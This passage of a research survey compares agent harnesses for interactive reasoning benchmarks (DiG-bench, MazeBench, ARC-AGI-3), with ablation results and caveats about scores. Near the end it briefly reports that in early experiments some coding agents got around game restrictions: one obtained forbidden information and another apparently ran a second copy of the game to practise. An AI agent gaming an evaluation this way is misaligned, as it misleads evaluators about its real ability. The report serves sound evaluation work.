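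At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games of DiG-bench in one of three runs with Schema, compared with 19 in the basic harness. It averaged 20.3 wins with Schema and 18.0 without it. The difference was much larger at medium effort, where the averages were 19.3 and 8.7. Schema evidently replaced much of the reasoning the model would otherwise have had to do. Over all nine runs, Astra won 178 of 189 games with Schema and 125 with the basic harness. Twelve of the 53 extra wins were in the hardest tier, where Astra won only 5 of 27 games with the basic harness.

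MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms and 100 gems, tests whether a model's knowledge lasts. After 20,673 actions, GPT-6 Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 in Codex. It finished with 33, slightly above the median of 29 for the 50 best human players, though the best player collected 80. Around action 2,600, the model learned that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the conversation at least 20 times, the model encountered ice in a new room. It added the room's layout to the program but left the movement code unchanged. A search then found a 38-action route to a gem, and every step went as predicted. By about action 20,000, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

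### Removing one part at a time

Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema mattered by running reduced versions of it with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
| Without search | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking predictions during play | 52.4% |

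Removing the checks during play did the most harm. On one level of ls20, the player has limited energy and can refill it at yellow stations. The model assumed a station could be reused and committed to a 43-action plan. The first action showed that a used station disappears. Without the check, the harness carried out the other 42 actions, and the player ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions in the version without these checks came after a failed prediction in the same plan.

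The replay caught a less obvious error in ar25, where the model changed its program to handle a piece whose selection marker was hidden behind a target. The change helped on the current level but reduced the program's correct predictions on the first level from 16 out of 16 to 1 out of 16. The version without replay had no automatic warning of this.

In cn04, where the player joins pieces at their connectors, the prose version kept revisiting the rules for connecting them and needed 1,219 actions for one level. The full system tested arrangements in code and needed 279.

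The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the main evaluation, full Schema with the same model averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this test. The test's limit of 2,000 actions per game can't explain the difference, because the model completed all its solved levels in the main runs well within that limit. Variation between runs may therefore be about as large as the effect of removing the replay. Part of the loss in the bottom row also comes from wasted actions rather than a failure to find the rules.

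### Programs compared with written notes

Rodionov ran a more controlled comparison in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Four versions of an agent played the 25 public games once each. All four could run Python, but they had different instructions:

- **Text:** keep a written description of the rules.
- **Program:** also keep a program that simulates the game.
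- **Simplified:** also respond to regular prompts to simplify the program, for example by replacing special cases with a shared rule.
- **Verified:** also use a fixed format for the program and run supplied tools that replay the history.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
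| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The verified version always came first, sometimes by very little, and used roughly two to three and a half times as much computation as the text version. Requiring a program without the other measures didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. Writing and maintaining a simulator takes effort that the model could otherwise spend on the game. A better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of the added requirements. (The two GPT-5.6 Sol rows used an updated harness, so they aren't directly comparable with the rows above.)

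Rodionov's results also make Schema's advantage harder to interpret. Several groups have now tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games:

| Set-up | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and summaries (OpenAI) | 38.3% |
| Codex (Zeng and colleagues) | 62.3% |
| World model and memory system (*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*) | 85.1% |
| Codex with a text description of the rules (Rodionov) | 96.0% |
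| Schema | 96.7% |
| Codex with a verified program (Rodionov) | 98.8% |

Rodionov's text version also ran in Codex, but it scored 34 points higher than Codex did in the test by Zeng and colleagues, and almost as high as Schema. Rodionov instructed the model to keep an explicit account of the rules and to explain each lost attempt before trying again. Time and action limits differed between the studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that much of the gain comes from making the model state and revise its theory, and that executable code adds a smaller amount for a model this strong.

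GPT-6 Astra seems to do some of this without being told to. According to ARC Prize, it wrote game mechanics as logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. It had no tools for applying these rules, but still scored almost perfectly with the provider adapter. At least on these games, a model can apply rules as precisely as a program would without writing one, though it can't automatically check the rules against the history.

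The open system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* keeps files of reusable scripts, confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. The list of ruled-out hypotheses can keep an agent from returning to a false idea after the evidence against it has left the context window. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games, but one ARC-AGI-3 entry switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six of its nine hours, and one ARC-AGI-2 entry used such weights from the start. Frieder credits the results to many design and training choices together, so the results don't show how much the files contributed.

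More support from the harness doesn't always help. Tufa Labs' early competition entry, the Duck, lets a small open model play by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize's report on the June milestone prize, the team found that its hand-built tools made the model perform worse. Aioanei and colleagues added automatic summaries of the game to every turn of a similar system. On ten games, the system completed 41 to 43 levels with the summaries and 45 without them. The summaries left too little room for the model's own history.

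### Why Schema helped on DiG-bench

General agent software also lets models write code and keep files, but it did not improve results on DiG-bench's hardest games. It can help a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, though. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of a series of ARC-AGI-3 levels on its own and 65.8% when run in the agent software Prime Agent. Wiping what Prime Agent had stored made no difference, so the gain came from how it played, not from accumulated knowledge.

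DiG-bench has less room for this kind of improvement, because its short text screens are easy to read and extra memory adds little. The models' main problem is that they don't know the rules, and being able to run code doesn't solve this unless they use it to test their theories.

Schema's tools are built for such tests, as one of the public games illustrates. The player has to find out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. Practice questions are free, but each wrong answer in the quiz that follows costs a life. On level 3, GPT-6 Astra went through three theories:

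| Theory in the program | Next test results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The string ends in a | b, c, d, ab and ba rejected | ba refutes it |
| The string starts and ends in a | aa, aba and ac accepted | ac refutes it |
| The string has more a's than b's | baa and cad accepted, abba rejected | All three fit |

Each of the last three tests could have refuted the final theory or a close rival. The program also reproduced all 107 earlier results that the harness could check. Astra then answered all eight quiz questions correctly and won the game, losing one life. In three runs with the basic harness at the same effort, it failed at level 3, 4 or 5.

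This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. On DiG-bench, Zeng and colleagues compared Schema only with the basic harness, and the earlier tests of general agent software used other models. GPT-6 Astra might also have done better in Codex than in the basic harness, so we can't tell how much of the gain is specific to Schema.

### Programs that fit the record but are wrong

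An empty mismatch set means only that a program fits the recorded results. A program that listed every recorded situation and its result would pass the replay but predict nothing new. Rodionov's prompts to simplify are meant to discourage such programs, and Schema's MazeBench program covered about ten recorded results per line, so it can't have been just a list. But preferring simple programs can also favour a false rule. The incorrect version of the five-cell program is simpler than the correct one, which has the extra condition `and key`.

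A program can also fail because it leaves something out of the state. In the five-cell game, no rule about L and R could fit the whole record without a variable for the swapped controls. Some states are much harder to encode, such as the hidden selection marker in ar25 or the piece in cn04 that grows and gains connectors. Rodionov's replay requires all 4,096 cells of a predicted screen to match, so an agent may work on predicting decoration that has no effect on the game. Exact matching wouldn't work in games of chance, because even a program with the true rules would mispredict individual results.

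The code can contain mistakes. Aioanei and colleagues examined 40 levels on which their model had failed in one play but succeeded in another. In 13 of them, the model's code included an incorrect measurement, search or simulator. Checking the code against the game can reveal a mismatch, but the model still has to work out the missing idea. One of Rodionov's verified agents used 1,008 actions on the first level of a game, compared with a human baseline of 61.

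Some of the highest scores also overstate how much a harness adds. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, whereas AVO's result comes from the public ones, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. The two scores therefore aren't directly comparable. Agents that can run code may also get around a game's restrictions. In Rodionov's early experiments, one agent obtained information it wasn't supposed to have, and another apparently started a second copy of the game to practise on. Rodionov blocked both methods before the experiments reported here.

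Finally, a score that seems to measure the model's ability also depends partly on the search algorithm, which finds the route once the model has inferred the rules. On level 5 of ls20, Opus 4.8 without search had a program that passed all 252 checks at the start of the level, but it worked out its route by hand and needed 233 actions. Full Schema needed 65. A search inside the model's own program usually finds a working plan only if the program's rules are right, at least for that level. The programs in *Witness*, by contrast, submitted one path after another to the real game.
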